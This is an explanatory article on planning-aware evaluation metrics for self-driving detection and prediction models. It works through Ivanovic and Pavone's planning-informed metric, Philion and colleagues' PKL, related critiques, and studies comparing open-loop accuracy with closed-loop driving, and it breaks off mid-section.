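# Marco Pavone's planning-aware evaluation metrics for perception and prediction models

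## Why equally accurate outputs can differ in danger

Planning-aware evaluation metrics score the parts of a self-driving system that locate other road users and forecast their motion. Ordinary accuracy scores weight an error by its size, while planning-aware ones give it more weight if it would change how the vehicle drives. Boris Ivanovic and Marco Pavone proposed such a metric for forecasts in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) and extended it to detection later that year in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*. Pavone is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University and, according to NVIDIA's profile *Marco Pavone*, the company's vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research. Ivanovic completed a doctorate under Pavone at Stanford in 2021 and is a senior research scientist and manager in NVIDIA's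 autonomous vehicle research group, according to the company's profile *Boris Ivanovic*.

The metrics are meant for driving systems that work as a chain. A detector uses sensor data to find the current position of each agent (any other road user nearby). A predictor takes those positions and forecasts where the agents will move in the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path that takes the ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle itself) smoothly to its goal without hitting anyone. This division lets engineers give each component its own objective and test. But Guan, Liu and colleagues write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that it may also lead detectors to optimize scores only weakly related to planning, and predictors to produce futures that the planner cannot use well. Newer "end-to-end" systems train the whole chain around the final driving behavior, though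 many keep recognizable detection and prediction stages.

### The standard accuracy scores

Researchers test a predictor by running it on recorded traffic and comparing its forecasts with the ground truth, which is where the agents actually went. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast and true positions, averaged over the steps of the forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. If a forecast for a car is off by 0.5 meters after one second, 1 meter after two and 3 meters after three, the ADE is (0.5 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.5 meters and the FDE is 3 meters.

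Some predictors offer several candidate paths for each agent. Evaluators usually score only the best candidate, which *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines as the one whose endpoint is closest to the agent's true endpoint. Other predictors output a probability distribution over paths and are scored by negative log-likelihood (NLL), the negative logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model assigned to what the agent did. Lower scores are better. A model that gave the true path a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.05 scores 3.0. These measures are still standard; *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), another recent review, lists the same three.

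Intersection-over-union (IoU) scores a detected box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. If a car's true box is 4 meters long and 2 meters wide, and a detected box of the same size sits 1 meter too far forward, the boxes share 6 square meters and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. A box half a meter too far to the left or right also has an IoU of 0.6.

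To compute average precision (AP), a tester counts a detection as correct if its IoU with a real object passes a set threshold. Some benchmarks use a distance threshold instead, including nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. As the tester accepts detections of lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. AP is the average of these precision values, each weighted by the recall gained at that point. A detector that finds half the objects without a false alarm, and then reaches 80% recall at a precision of 0.8, has an AP of roughly 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes such as cars and pedestrians.

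### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

All of these are open-loop scores, computed on a fixed recording, so the model's outputs don't change what happens next. This makes the test quick to run and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot capture accumulating errors, interaction between road users or recovery from a mistake. In closed-loop evaluation, a planner acts on the outputs, usually in simulation, and the score measures the resulting collisions, progress along the route and traffic violations. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that this takes hours per model in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and that results vary widely from run to run.

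Measuring the distance between a system's planned path and the recorded one could replace closed-loop testing if both ranked systems in the same order. Wang and colleagues compared this error with the closed-loop driving score in CARLA for seven driving systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43). The negative sign is expected, since smaller errors should go with better driving, but with seven systems a correlation of that size is indistinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, with an error of 0.92.

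Those distances concern the ego vehicle's own path, so the result applies to forecasts of other agents only by analogy. Still, some of the reasons Guan and colleagues give for such disagreements are general. Recorded data contain only situations that a competent human driver got into, whereas a vehicle driving itself gets into situations of its own making. A distance score can also penalize a path that was a good alternative to the recorded one.

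### The asymmetry argument

Ivanovic and Pavone start from the simpler point that displacement error ignores direction. In their example, a human driver is about to turn right next to the ego vehicle. Two forecasts of the driver's path are equally far from the actual path, so they have the same ADE and FDE. One leaves the ego vehicle's plan unchanged, while the other causes the planner to order an unnecessary safety maneuver. With the earlier numbers, a forecast that drifts 0.5, 1 and 3 meters toward the ego vehicle's path has an ADE of 1.5 meters, and so does a forecast that drifts away from it by the same amounts.

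Ivanovic and Pavone give a similar example for detection. The detector places a neighboring car's box slightly off, and the ego vehicle swerves or brakes to avoid a car that was never in the way. IoU depends only on the overlap between the boxes, so an equal shift away from the ego vehicle would have scored the same but done no harm. They call this difference in consequences asymmetry.

Both of these cases are false alarms. The reverse mistake is potentially much worse. The planner carries on because the forecast has the neighboring car staying clear, but the car cuts across. Ivanovic and Pavone's stated aim covers this mistake too, since they want a metric that separates harmless errors from catastrophic ones and weights the catastrophic ones more.

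A score that depends only on distance must rate equally large errors the same, even when one is more dangerous. The examples don't show how much this matters in practice. If every predictor made dangerous and harmless errors in the same proportion, the one with the lowest ADE would also be the safest, and a planning-aware score would produce the same ranking with more computation. A new metric helps in choosing between models only if they differ in where they make their errors, and a drawing of an intersection can't show whether they do.

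### Planning KL Divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) had already made a similar criticism of detector metrics in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They observed that the usual scores penalize missing a distant parked car as much as missing a car that brakes hard just in front. They proposed Planning KL Divergence (PKL), which passes the detector's output through a planner and measures how much detection errors change the plan.

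The planner is a neural network that Philion and colleagues trained on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Its input is a bird's-eye view of the scene: pedestrian crossings, walkways and parking areas, plus the boxes of all objects over the previous two seconds. Its output is a series of heat maps, one for every quarter of a second over roughly the next four seconds, each giving the probability that the ego vehicle will be in any particular 0.3-meter square. To score a detector, they run the planner on the true objects, run it again on the detected objects, and compute

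PKL = Σ D_KL( P_true ‖ P_detected ), summed over the future time steps,

where D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. To see how it behaves, collapse the heat map to two options. With the true objects the planner gives "continue" a probability of 0.9 and "stop" 0.1. If a detection error moves this to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.01. If a phantom car in the lane flips it to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76.

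PKL behaves as its design would suggest. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from the true objects in a scene, PKL got worse the nearer or faster the deleted vehicles were. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a hand-designed score that combines mAP with penalties for errors in properties such as position and orientation, stayed roughly the same. The researchers also used PKL to rank moments in the output of MEGVII, then a state-of-the-art detector. In the worst, a false detection right in front of the ego vehicle made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards. In the best, MEGVII reported several nonexistent pedestrians, but the ego vehicle was waiting at a light and they did not affect its plan.

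To test whether this matches human judgment, Philion and colleagues ran a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Respondents watched two-second animations of the same scene with two sets of faulty detections and chose the set they thought more dangerous. Each set had small random errors in position, size and heading, a 5% chance of missing any object, and exactly one false detection per frame. The survey included only pairs that NDS and PKL ranked in opposite order. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, people agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time and with NDS's 21%.

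The survey is decent evidence for a narrow claim. It used only pairs on which the two scores disagreed, which makes the comparison sharp but doesn't show how often they disagree. NDS scores a whole dataset, so the researchers had to approximate it for single scenes, and the approximation may explain some of the cases where workers disagreed with it. Some workers also misunderstood the task. They described the car, which the survey called Herbie to encourage empathy, as running into things when they had seen a false detection. The survey measured opinions about danger and involved no driving.

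Ivanovic and Pavone's main objection to PKL is that it depends on one particular neural planner. A bad PKL might be the detector's fault, or it might occur because the planner handles the detections worse than a better planner would. Some detectors might also suit some planners better than others. Philion and colleagues claim only that their planner is good enough, and their own figures partly support the objection, since the planner's most likely position was on average 1.27 meters from where the ego vehicle actually went. The planner also isn't given a route, so at an intersection it has to assign probability to turns the vehicle was never going to make, and a detection error on one of those roads can still change the score.

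How much this matters depends on who is using the metric. A company that has settled on a planner could put it inside PKL and measure how well a detector serves that planner, which is probably what the company wants to know. A public ranking has no settled planner to use, yet PKL was intended partly for public rankings. Philion reported in *Implementing Planning KL-Divergence* that nuScenes was adding it to its detection leaderboard. Ivanovic and Pavone also objected that real vehicles mostly used other kinds of planner, such as trajectory optimization and graph search. That objection is weaker now, at least in research, where the literature on learned planners has grown large, as the review by Guan and colleagues shows.

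### Four requirements for a better metric

Ivanovic and Pavone drew several requirements from this criticism for any task-aware metric, meaning one that accounts for what the outputs are used for. The metric should capture asymmetry, since the central fault of the existing scores is that they don't. It should be computationally feasible to run on large modern datasets. It should also be interpretable, so that users can understand a model's score and put it in context.

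The remaining requirement is that a metric be task-aware but *method-agnostic*, meaning that it should reflect planning in general without relying on any specific planner. Ivanovic and Pavone give two reasons. Practitioners use different planners, so a metric tied to one planner is less useful to people who use others. A planner may also need its input in a certain format, which would give an unfair advantage to predictors that produce that format. This requirement rules out PKL and the obvious equivalent for forecasts, which is to run a planner on the predicted futures and on the true ones and compare the two plans.

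Requiring a metric to be neutral between planning methods is demanding, since comparing plans is the most direct way to find out whether an error changed the plan. Ivanovic and Pavone drop the planner and keep a cost function, a formula that scores possible ego motions and that many different planners could minimize. They then weight each agent's error by how sensitive the cost is to that agent's position. It is debatable whether this is neutral between methods, because someone still has to choose what goes into the formula.

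The July 2021 paper applied the idea only to forecasting, in one simple simulation of vehicles avoiding each other, and left detection for future work. Ivanovic and Pavone (2022) published a longer paper at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium that June, with the same argument, four requirements and simulation. It added the case of the misplaced detection, a way to build planning sensitivity into average precision, and tests of an existing detector and predictor on real driving data from nuScenes.

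## How the planning-informed metric is computed

The cost function that Ivanovic and Pavone use is linear, with lower values for better driving:

c = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

Each feature φ measures something a driver cares about, such as the distance from the lane center or the closeness of another car, and its weight θ sets how much that feature counts. The features can depend on the current positions of everyone on the road, the ego vehicle's action and the forecast positions of the other agents. A linear formula is quick to compute, and because its terms are added together, a user can see which ones made a motion score badly.

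Ivanovic and Pavone learn the weights from recorded driving, because weights set by hand would reflect the judgment of whoever set them. They look for weights under which the lowest-cost motion is close to what the driver did. For real traffic, they use recordings of human drivers so that the weights don't reflect any particular planning software.

### Learning the weights

The learning method comes from Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012). Inverse optimal control looks for a cost function that would make the observed actions the best choice, whereas ordinary optimal control finds the best actions for a given cost function. Because real drivers are imperfect, the method assumes that they usually, but not always, choose low-cost actions. It treats the probability of a sequence of actions as proportional to exp(−cost) and chooses the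 weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

To turn exp(−cost) into an actual probability, one has to add it up over every sequence of actions the driver might have taken, which quickly becomes unmanageable. Levine and Koltun avoid this by looking only at the neighborhood of the recorded path. There they replace the cost with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, for which the sum has an exact answer:

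log P ≈ −½ bᵀH⁻¹b + ½ log |H| − constant,

where b holds the slopes of the cost with respect to the driver's actions and H holds the curvatures. The first term lowers the probability if a small change in the actions would have reduced the cost. The second raises it if the cost climbs steeply on all sides of the recorded path.

If the cost has one feature, the squared distance x² from the lane center, with weight θ, then its slope is 2θx and its curvature is 2θ. The formula becomes −θx² + ½ log 2θ, apart from the constant, and is largest when θ = 1/(2x²). A driver who is typically 0.2 meters off center gets a weight of 12.5, and one who is typically 0.5 meters off gets a weight of 2.

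Because the method ignores distant alternatives, the driving has to be only *locally* optimal, meaning that no small change would have improved it. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. A method that assumed the whole route was optimal would have to conclude that the driver wanted the detour. In their navigation test, an earlier method that made this assumption never learned the right behavior from locally optimal examples, however many it was given, while theirs did. However, their method learns nothing from the choice of route when the route was a good one. It also needs features with well-behaved derivatives, so a penalty that switches on the moment a wheel touches a solid line would work poorly.

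### From sensitivity to weight

With the weights fixed, the planning sensitivity g for an agent is the size of the gradient of the cost c with respect to that agent's position. If moving a cyclist 10 centimeters in the direction that affects the cost most changes it by 0.03, the sensitivity to the cyclist is 0.3 per meter. Standard automatic differentiation software computes these gradients.

Ivanovic and Pavone then multiply each agent's ordinary error by a weight f and take the average over the N agents in the scene:

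PI-metric = (1/N) Σₐ f(a, g) · Metric(a)

"Metric" can be ADE, FDE or any other accuracy score computed per agent. They suggest two weights:

- Normalized: f = 1 + gₐ / Σ g
- Softmax: f = 1 + exp(gₐ) / Σ exp(g)

Each fraction is one agent's share of a total, so it lies between 0 and 1. This keeps f between 1 and 2, so an error counts for at most twice its raw size. The following example uses an invented scene with three agents.

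| Agent | Sensitivity | ADE | Normalized weight | Softmax weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car merging ahead | 0.6 | 2 m | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| Cyclist alongside | 0.3 | 1 m | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Pedestrian on sidewalk | 0.1 | 3 m | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The plain average of the three errors is 2.0 meters. The planning-informed ADE is 2.6 meters with normalized weights and 2.65 with softmax. Even with normalized weights, the pedestrian contributes slightly more to the score than the merging car (3.3 against 3.2 before averaging), although its sensitivity is a sixth of the car's.

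The sensitivity weights also have less effect when there are more agents, as at a busy intersection, where it matters most which agents the predictor gets right. The extra shares add up to 1 however many agents there are, so with N agents the planning-informed score equals the plain average error plus 1/N times the sensitivity-weighted average error. Suppose one agent has all the sensitivity, one forecast is off by 3 meters and the rest by 1 meter. With two agents, the score is 3.5 if the bad forecast is for the agent with the sensitivity and 2.5 if it is for the other. With twenty agents, the scores are 1.25 and 1.15.

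### The head-on example

Ivanovic and Pavone first tried the metric in a simulation in which an ego vehicle drives to a fixed goal without hitting another vehicle. The cost function has four terms: the squared distance to the goal, the squared control effort, and two collision terms, one for the other vehicle's current position and one for its predicted position a step later. Each collision term is a Gaussian that is high when the two vehicles are close and falls toward zero as they separate.

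The driving records were 64 runs of GA3C-CADRL, a collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning. Using more runs barely changed the result. The learned weights were 1.21 for the goal, 4.19 for control effort, and 0.37 and 0.35 for the collision terms. The high weight on control effort fits the policy's behavior of holding a steady speed and turning as little as possible. Ivanovic and Pavone note that the policy's training reward for reaching the goal was four times the penalty for a collision, close to the ratio of the learned goal weight to the collision weights (about 3.4). That match may be partly luck, since the goal weight multiplies a squared distance, which can be any size, while the collision weights multiply a bump of limited height.

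In the test scene another agent approaches head-on. Two forecasts of its path both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. One veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The other steers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. For the agent's true path the sensitivity is 0.57. The weight in this example is neither of the two above but

f = 1 + max(0, g − g_truth).

The forecast that veers in gets a weight of 1 + 0.90 − 0.57 = 1.33 and a planning-informed ADE of about 0.100. The one that steers away gets a weight of 1 and stays at 0.075, so the bad forecast scores 33% higher. Ivanovic and Pavone give the figure as 25% in both papers, probably because they divided the difference by the larger number (0.075 is 25% below 0.100).

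The switch to a third weight was necessary because, with only one other agent in the scene, that agent's share is always 100%. The normalized and softmax weights would therefore be exactly 2 for both forecasts, and the metric would score them the same. The third weight compares an agent with its own true path instead of with other agents. It also passes the paper's sanity check, in which the other agent is too far out of the way to matter, all sensitivities are near zero, and the score equals the ordinary ADE. But it has no upper limit, so it can more than double an error, which the other two weights cannot do.

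### The detection version

Average precision needs a different adjustment because it counts detections as correct or incorrect instead of averaging their errors. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) lists the official nuScenes thresholds for the distance between the detected and true centers as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters. The final score averages the results across these thresholds. Ivanovic and Pavone divide the threshold by 1 + g, so the detector has to be more accurate on agents that matter to the plan.

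Suppose a detector places a car 0.9 meters from its true position. The detection fails the ordinary threshold of 0.5 meters and passes those of 1, 2 and 4 meters. If the sensitivity to the car is 1, the thresholds shrink to 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 meters, and the detection passes only the last two. A parked car with a sensitivity of zero keeps the original thresholds. Because the rule can only tighten the thresholds, it can lower a detector's score or leave it unchanged, but not raise it.

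This catches boxes that are slightly out of place, but it doesn't change how missed agents and phantom cars are counted, and these are probably the most dangerous errors a detector can make. An agent the detector missed altogether counts as one missed object whether it is a parked van or a car braking just ahead. A phantom car in the middle of an empty lane was already a false detection at every threshold, so it also counts the same as before.

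The size of the adjustment also depends on the scale of the cost function. Doubling all the learned weights would leave the best motions unchanged, but it would double every sensitivity and shrink the thresholds further. As the lane-center example shows, this scale depends on the recorded drivers, with more consistent driving producing larger weights. Normalized shares avoid this problem because the scale cancels out.

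### Problems visible in the formulas

Some further weaknesses follow from the formulas alone. They are deductions, with no experiment behind them.

The most serious problem is with missed hazards. In the head-on scene, the forecast that the oncoming agent will steer away has a lower sensitivity than the truth, so max(0, 0.21 − 0.57) is zero and the error gets no extra weight, even though a planner relying on that forecast would expect a clear path when an agent was coming straight at the vehicle. Normalized weights would be worse still, because the error would lower its own weight. If the scene also contained an agent with a sensitivity of 0.3, a correct forecast would give the oncoming agent a weight of 1 + 0.57/0.87 = 1.66, but the wrong forecast would give it 1 + 0.21/0.51 = 1.41.

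Computing the sensitivity at the agent's true position would prevent that, but it would also remove the asymmetry, because two equally large errors about the same agent would always get the same weight. Using the absolute difference between the two sensitivities instead would keep the false alarm's weight at 1.33 and give the missed hazard a weight of 1.36.

The Gaussian collision term causes trouble at very short distances. For a bump of width σ, the term is exp(−d²/2σ²) and its gradient has size (d/σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²), which is zero at the center and largest at d = σ. With σ set to 2 meters for illustration and a weight of 1:

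| Distance between centers | Collision term | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.2 m | 0.995 | 0.050 |
| 2 m | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| 5 m | 0.044 | 0.055 |

An agent placed almost on top of the ego vehicle gets about the same sensitivity as one 5 meters away. Real vehicles can't be that close without having crashed, so for accurate outputs this matters only if the bump is much wider than a car. But wrong outputs can place an object that close. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) shows two scenes from a real detector in which a misplaced object overlapped the ego vehicle.

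For nuScenes, the cost function has six terms: distance from the lane center, deviation from the lane's direction, distance to the goal, control effort, and two collision terms. As printed, each collision term depends only on the nearest agent, either now or, on average across the forecasts, over the next three seconds. The minimum of several distances changes only when the smallest one does, so every other agent has a gradient of zero. The term for current positions would therefore be sensitive to a pedestrian on the sidewalk 3 meters away but not to a car braking 8 meters ahead. This conflicts with Ivanovic and Pavone's remark that distance is a poor guide to importance, because the nearest agents are usually people on sidewalks. Their illustrations also mark a group of crossing pedestrians as influential, which the printed formula could hardly produce, so the code probably handles agents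 separately.

Strictly, the gradient measures how sensitive the cost is, although Ivanovic and Pavone treat it as a measure of how sensitive the plan is. A planner chooses the lowest-cost motion, so its choice changes only if the costs of some motions change relative to others. When the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light and a pedestrian walks past the bumper, the pedestrian's exact position affects the cost, but waiting is still the best option. Measuring the effect on the plan would require a second derivative, which describes how the agent's position changes the slope of the cost with respect to the ego vehicle's own actions.

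### Li and Yang's objections

Li and Yang, who worked at the self-driving company QCraft, object that a gradient describes the cost only near one point, so it can be misleading about large errors. In their counterexample, the cost of being at distance d from an object is 1/d. They estimate the effect of an error by multiplying the gradient at the true distance by the size of the error.

| True distance | Perceived distance | Gradient estimate | Actual change in cost |
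| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 1 × 0.1 = 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.100 |

The estimate ranks the error at 2 meters as worse, but the error at 1 meter changes the cost more.

The published metric differs slightly in that it takes the gradient at the forecast position, which here gives 0.123 and 0.080, the correct order. But it is easy to find a pair of errors on which this version fails too. Perceiving an object at 1 meter when it is 2 meters away, or at 2 meters when it is 1 meter away, changes the cost by 0.5. The metric estimates 1.0 for the first error and only 0.25 for the second, where the object is closer than it seems.

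Li and Yang's objection is stronger than they made it, because the weights lie between 1 and 2. An error of 0.1 meters can therefore score at most 0.2, while an error of 0.5 meters scores at least 0.5, so their second case always scores worse, wherever one takes the gradient. Computing the cost with the true positions and again with the reported positions, then taking the difference, would address this objection without a planner. The result would still measure a change in cost rather than a change in the plan, a problem Li and Yang's own metric addresses by comparing the ego vehicle's possible actions.

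They also point out that their metric, like every planning-based metric, still depends on a planner, in this case a differentiable cost function with particular weights. They don't consider this necessarily a drawback, but it means that users should validate the planner first and compare scores only if they come from the same planner. The same detection error can matter much more for one vehicle than for another, as in the case of two of their test vehicles. At 14 meters per second, one brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 meters to stop, while the other brakes harder and needs about 20. If the detector misses a stationary obstacle 25 meters ahead, the harder-braking vehicle loses its chance to stop in time, but the gentler one would not have stopped in time anyway.

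Ivanovic and Pavone argue that their metric is neutral because a cost function sets the goal of planning and leaves the method open. This is a good answer to the worry about favoring one planning algorithm, and learning the cost function from human drivers avoids copying any company's software. But the learned function can still reflect those drivers' preferences. Levine and Koltun applied their method to simulated driving by people acting as an aggressive driver, an evasive driver and a tailgater, and the cost function learned from the tailgater was lowest just behind other cars.

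A cost function learned from ordinary drivers may be neutral enough for a public ranking, since the same weights are used to score every detector or predictor. A company could substitute its own planner's cost function, as with PKL, if that function is differentiable, but its scores would then not be comparable with another company's.

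## What driving data and simulation show

The head-on example was designed to separate a harmful forecast from a harmless one. To use the metric on real traffic, Ivanovic and Pavone learned the six-term cost function from 128 nuScenes scenes with human drivers. They used the true current and future positions of the other agents, so that the flaws of a particular detector or predictor couldn't affect the weights.

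| Term | Learned weight |
| --- | --- |
| Distance from the lane center | 1.722 |
| Deviation from the lane's direction | 0.562 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.000003 |
| Closeness of other agents now | 11.865 |
| Control effort | 1.352 |
| Expected closeness over the next 3 seconds | 0.241 |

The goal weight is tiny because it multiplies a squared distance, which can be very large. The two collision weights are easier to compare, since each multiplies the same kind of bump-shaped function of distance. At equal distances, an agent's current position counts about 49 times as much as its predicted position. Ivanovic and Pavone remark that drivers strongly prefer to keep away from others, but they don't discuss the imbalance. It may arise because the agent that is nearest now is often the one that will come nearest in the next three seconds, so the fitting procedure could assign most of the effect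 to either term.

The imbalance affects the scores. With the 2-meter bump from the earlier illustration, sensitivity to an agent peaks at about 3.6 per meter for detection but only 0.07 for prediction. A 2-meter detection threshold would shrink to 0.43 meters for the most sensitive agent, which is a severe test. Softmax weights on forecasts would barely differ. In a scene with ten agents, if one has the peak sensitivity and the rest have none, that agent gets a weight of 1.107 and the others get 1.099. Normalized weights would still separate them.

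To check the cost function, Ivanovic and Pavone computed a low-cost path for each validation scene and compared it with the human driver's. They then averaged the largest error from each scene. Adding the term for predicted positions reduced this average from 0.627 to 0.585 meters in the x direction and from 0.696 to 0.661 meters in the y direction, or about 4 centimeters in each.

These errors are small enough to suggest that the formula describes ordinary driving fairly well. But planning sensitivity comes only from the collision terms, and a path can match a human's closely just by staying in the lane and steering smoothly. Ivanovic and Pavone don't report repeating the comparison without the collision terms, which would show how much those terms contribute.

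### One detector and one predictor

In the first of three evaluations, Ivanovic and Pavone added random noise to agents' true positions and found that planning sensitivity rose linearly with the amount of noise. They take this as a sign that the metric behaves sensibly, since worse detections are more likely to affect the plan. However, ordinary distance errors also rise with noise. And because the noise had no preferred direction, the test can't show whether the metric separates dangerous errors from harmless ones of the same size.

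The second evaluation applied the sensitivity-scaled thresholds to MEGVII, which Philion and colleagues had also examined. The detector's average precision for cars fell, and Ivanovic and Pavone conclude that it makes errors likely to affect planning. But scaling the thresholds this way can never raise a score, and it would also lower the score of a detector with small errors everywhere. Tightening all the thresholds equally, or scoring a second detector, would have shown whether MEGVII's errors were unusually concentrated on important agents. The errors with the highest sensitivity were phantom objects right next to the ego vehicle. Tighter thresholds rarely affect how such errors are scored, so these errors probably explain little of the drop.

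For the third result, they grouped the errors of Trajectron++, a predictor they had developed with two colleagues, by planning sensitivity. Its most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles that most affected planning. For pedestrians, its full probability distribution did equally well at low and high sensitivity and worse in between. This is the most informative of the three results because it shows that a real predictor's errors can vary with an agent's importance to planning. It doesn't show that this pattern differs between predictors. They tested only one detector and one predictor, so the results also can't show whether the metrics would change how models rank.

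None of Ivanovic and Pavone's experiments compares the planning-informed metric's scores with closed-loop driving, although their abstract says the experiments validate it as a better estimate of closed-loop performance. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* that neither Ivanovic and Pavone nor the other researchers who had proposed driving-specific detection metrics had shown that their metric tracked driving performance better than mean average precision. No later study appears to have tested the planning-informed metric in this way. Other studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether the problem is real and whether weighting errors by importance would solve it.

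### How often equal accuracy hides a different plan

Jingyu Wang's *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) measures how often forecasts with identical accuracy scores lead to different plans. The predictor forecasts whole scenes, pairing a future for the ego vehicle with a future for the traffic, such as "we go, they yield." Wang broke up these pairings but left every agent's forecast paths and probabilities unchanged. The planner chose differently in 3.0% of route evaluations at one setting and 8.1% at a more sensitive one, across 1,400 recorded scenes from the Argoverse 2 dataset.

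Equally accurate forecasts can therefore lead to different plans, though in this test they usually didn't. It remained unclear whether the changed plans were better or worse. The planning-informed metric probably wouldn't detect the difference either, because it also scores each agent's forecast separately.

### Better forecasts and better driving

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more accurate predictors produce better driving. It used 50 scenes from nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. In each scene, the ego vehicle and another agent would reach the same spot within three seconds of each other. The other agents followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did.

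The researchers tested each predictor with two planners. The simple one uses only the most likely forecast for each agent. The contingency planner makes a plan for each of several possible futures, and all the plans start the same way so that it can delay choosing between them. The researchers also made a "Mini" version of each neural predictor by halving its width or depth. In the table below, forecast error is the ADE of the best of six candidate paths on the datasets used for training, and driving scores run from 0 to 1.

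| Predictor | Forecast error | Score, simple planner | Score, contingency planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.693 | 0.836 | 4% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 2% |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 8% |
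| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 m | 0.580 | 0.805 | 4% |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR but did better with the contingency planner and equally well with the simple one. This is limited evidence against accuracy scores because the two models were equally accurate on the kind of data used for the driving test. Both had an error of 0.64 meters on recordings from nuPlan, which neither had trained on. The collision rates also correspond to only one collision in 50 scenes for one model and four for the other. Since an at-fault collision reduces a scene's score to zero, three scenes could account for the whole difference in score.

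The choice of planner mattered more than the choice among the neural predictors. Even with perfect forecasts, the simple planner collided in 12% of scenes. When paired with the simple planner, forecasts from basic physics, such as assuming constant speed, tied for the best score among real predictors (0.697), but they had the worst score when paired with the contingency planner (0.748). A single ranking of predictors, with or without planning weights, therefore can't be right for both planners.

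*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, a 2025 study of planners in nuPlan, shows a similar limit on what better forecasts can do. On a standard set of scenes, PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, had a driving score of 92.84 out of 100 with constant-velocity forecasts, 93.80 with perfect forecasts and 41.07 with none. On a set of 80 harder scenes, perfect forecasts raised its score from 42.52 to 46.96. A metric that identifies the better of two decent predictors may therefore be of little use in routine traffic and more useful in difficult situations.

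In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested three neural predictors with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenes. For each predictor, they correlated the forecast score in each scene with a driving score that combined safety, comfort and travel time. They negated average displacement error (ADE) so that higher scores meant more accurate forecasts. A useful score should therefore correlate positively with driving. The correlations ranged from −0.34 to −0.40, so the vehicle tended to drive better in scenes where the forecasts were worse.

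Differences between scenes are a more plausible explanation than bad forecasts improving driving. In fast, free-flowing traffic, the ego vehicle makes good progress, but forecasts miss by more meters because cars cover more ground. Correlations across scenes for a single predictor can't separate the effect of the scene from the effect of forecast quality, and they don't show which of two predictors a developer should choose.

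The same problem affects the replacement that Da and colleagues propose, ED-Eva:

Score = P · diversity − (1 − P) · ADE

P is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and diversity measures how widely the candidate paths spread. The idea is that a planner needs predictions that cover every plausible maneuver at a busy crossing, whereas accurate predictions are enough on a quiet highway. ED-Eva correlated with driving performance in the right direction, at +0.18 to +0.27, but explained only 3% to 7% of the variation between scenes.

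Some of ED-Eva's correlation with driving performance may reflect which scenes the planner handles well rather than the forecasts. Diversity and ADE are never negative, so for any given set of forecasts the score rises with P. For two of the predictors, diversity and negated ADE each correlated negatively with driving performance, and their combination correlated positively only when the scene classifier set the weights. Da and colleagues didn't include the planning-informed metric in their comparison.

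### The dynamics gap

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, offer an explanation for the poor match between prediction accuracy and driving performance. Suppose a predictor often wrongly expects neighboring cars to cut in. When it is tested on a recording, these errors only lower its accuracy somewhat. If the same predictor is used on the road, the planner brakes, the driver behind slows down or changes lanes, and the predictor then has to forecast traffic that was never in the recording. Tran and colleagues call this difference between recorded and actual driving the dynamics gap.

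To measure it, they used SUMMIT, a simulator with real-world maps and dense traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. They chose ten predictors, ranging from a constant-velocity model to large neural networks, and trained the learned ones on data from the simulator. Two were too slow to use for driving, so they tested each of the other eight in 50 scenarios with RVO, a simple planner that avoids velocities leading to a collision, and with DESPOT, which searches through many sampled futures. The driving score was the average of safety, speed and smoothness.

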